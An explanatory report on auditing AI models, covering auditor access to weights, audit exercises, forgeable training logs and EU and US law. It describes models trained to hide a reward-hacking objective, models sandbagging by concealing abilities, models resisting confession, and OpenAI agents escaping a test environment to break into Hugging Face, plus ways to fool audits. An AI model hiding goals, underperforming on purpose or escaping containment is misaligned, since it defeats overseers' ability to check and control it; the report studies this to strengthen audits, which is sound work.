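Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets miss failures such as backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, alter activations directly, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents and data help auditors choose tests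 and trace a problem to its cause.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least access to a model's outputs. This access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons to test outputs in every audit, but an auditor can't answer most of the five questions about training well from outputs.

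How much deeper access helps depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detector in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* More queries usually helped more than access to the internals for estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the internals mattered more for detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A detector trained on 100 transcripts with one layer of activations had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations. Training on 3,000 transcripts with the layer raised the average to 0.98. But even detectors with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from training.

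Developers object that auditors could leak a model or the trade secrets behind it. The worry is reasonable, because some internal measurements amount to the weights themselves. Suppose an auditor can see both the activations entering a layer and the layer's output before its non-linear step. If the auditor collects $n$ independent activation vectors of length $n$ as the columns of a matrix $A$, and the matching outputs as $Y$, then, ignoring offsets,

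$$Y=WA\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=YA^{-1}$$

About 4,096 tokens could expose a whole matrix that takes 4,096 inputs. Charnock and colleagues write that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A list of singular values is much safer to share, since infinitely many matrices have the same list.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. An auditor could send analysis code to the developer's servers and receive the results but never the weights. In one version, the auditor first develops the code on a mock model. Auditors could also work inside the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that companies already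 accept from their own employees. They also suspect that companies limit access partly because a thorough audit might expose poor risk management.

If the developer runs the analysis on its own servers, the auditor has to trust that it used the right model and inputs. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Given only the final yes-or-no prediction, their detector did no better than guessing. Its AUROC rose to about 0.7 on average when it also had the raw score and the activations from all three hidden layers. The classifiers were tiny, and the simulated developer passed on real activations from the substitute input rather than inventing them.

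### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning, and not to reveal this. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

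*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success in this exercise depended heavily on samples of the training data, so the result isn't clear evidence for the value of access to internals. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. An auditor working from internal statistics alone would have the weights but not the data, and no team was in that position. All four teams examined the same guilty model, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would accuse an innocent one.

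*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* comes closer on both points. Its auditors had the weights of five models, two of which were hiding an ability, but not their training data. After spending 160 person-hours on tests of behaviour and activations, they classified one model correctly. They missed one that was hiding an ability and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. In a further 80 hours they could also fine-tune the models, and they then classified two correctly.

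The opposing team deliberately made this hard by giving the benign models harmless quirks, such as too many double negatives, which looked suspicious and confused the activation probes. The most useful test was to fine-tune each model on a single correct answer to an exam question. This restored full performance in every model that had been hiding an ability, but it also improved some benign ones. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the result suggests how an audit might go wrong when the developer wants it to fail.

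The AI agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in only 22% of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. One tool, which altered the models' activations to try to make them more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. An auditor should therefore be wary of a confession that appears only when a model's activations have been altered.

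All these exercises use behaviour that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool that helps to find such behaviour may not help with behaviour that arises naturally.

### An outside investigation in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

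OpenAI first planned for two days, according to METR (2026), one of the investigating organisations. OpenAI invited the researchers back to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Redwood Research, which also published the findings, says the investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's own account of the incident.

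The researchers studied the agents' behavior largely through records that OpenAI selected. An audit of how a company trained a model would face the same difficulty if it relied on training records the company chose. But the return visits show that outside researchers can notice when records are incomplete and get more, at least if the company cooperates.

One response is to place evaluators inside companies for longer. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

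### Training logs that an auditor can replay

Auditors can learn things from a developer's records that they can't learn from internal statistics, such as whether the developer used one particular document in training. But a developer can falsify records, while statistics computed from the released weights at least describe the real model.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed using a replayable training log as evidence, which they called proof of learning. Rerunning the whole log would cost as much as the original training, so the checker reruns only some of the intervals between saved versions of the weights. If a developer has falsified $m$ of $n$ intervals and the checker reruns $k$ at random, the chance of hitting at least one false interval is about

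$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals and the checker reruns 20, using 2% of the training compute. If 100 intervals are false, the checker has an 88% chance of rerunning at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 2%. This is a serious weakness because a backdoor needs so little data that a developer could insert it during a short stretch of training.

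Jia and colleagues had the checker focus on the intervals with the largest weight changes, since a crude forgery would need a big jump somewhere. Other researchers later evaded this check with false logs that put honest training in those intervals and the forgery elsewhere. They also exploited the tolerance that checkers must allow for rounding.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea in 2023 with proof of training data. The developer commits to the data, its order and the saved weights by handing over hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. A model briefly predicts text better just after training on it, so each saved version should do unusually well on the batches that the log lists as most recent. Testing this only requires running the model, so the checker can test the whole log and rerun training, which takes much more compute, only for intervals that look wrong.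 They reported that their checks caught every attack then known against proof of learning.

The memorisation test is better at revealing listed data that the developer never used than at revealing data the developer used but didn't list. A model trained on everything in the log plus a few hundred secret documents would still have memorised the listed batches, so it could pass the test. To catch the extra documents, an auditor has to rerun the interval of training in which they were used. Internal statistics could help locate that interval, because an auditor who finds a suspicious direction in the final weights can search the saved versions of the model for the point where it first appeared and rerun that part.

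For all this, the checker needs the data, the code and many copies of the weights, far more than closed developers now share with outsiders. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this disclosure. It proves cryptographically that the developer ran an agreed training program on committed data and got the committed weights, without revealing any of them. The arithmetic has to match exactly, so a forger can't pass off discrepancies as rounding errors.

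The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system for an image network with 10 million weights. The developer needed about 15 minutes to produce the proof for each training step, with only 16 images per step, though the checker could verify it in a fraction of a second. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days, for a network hundreds of times smaller than a modest language model. Charnock and colleagues also conclude that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

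Even a perfect proof would show only that the weights came from the data the developer committed to. Someone would still have to check that data for poison and confirm that the model the developer serves to the public is the one in the proof.

### What the law allows

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

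Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission carry out an evaluation if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to judge whether a provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though the wording seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but the article gives private auditors no right of access. The Commission's own capacity is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

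Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers the training process and the origin of the data, and to give it to the regulator on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. All providers must also publish a summary of their training content. An auditor can learn from this summary which large sources a developer declares, but not whether the training data included a particular novel. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies may still be bound by these rules even if they don't release a model.

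Under a separate code of practice, companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues think it could mean anything from querying the model to full access to its internals, depending on how risky the model is.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. None of the three gives an outside auditor a right to a model's weights or training logs. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury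 and catastrophic risk. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would impose audit requirements on the developers of the most advanced models.
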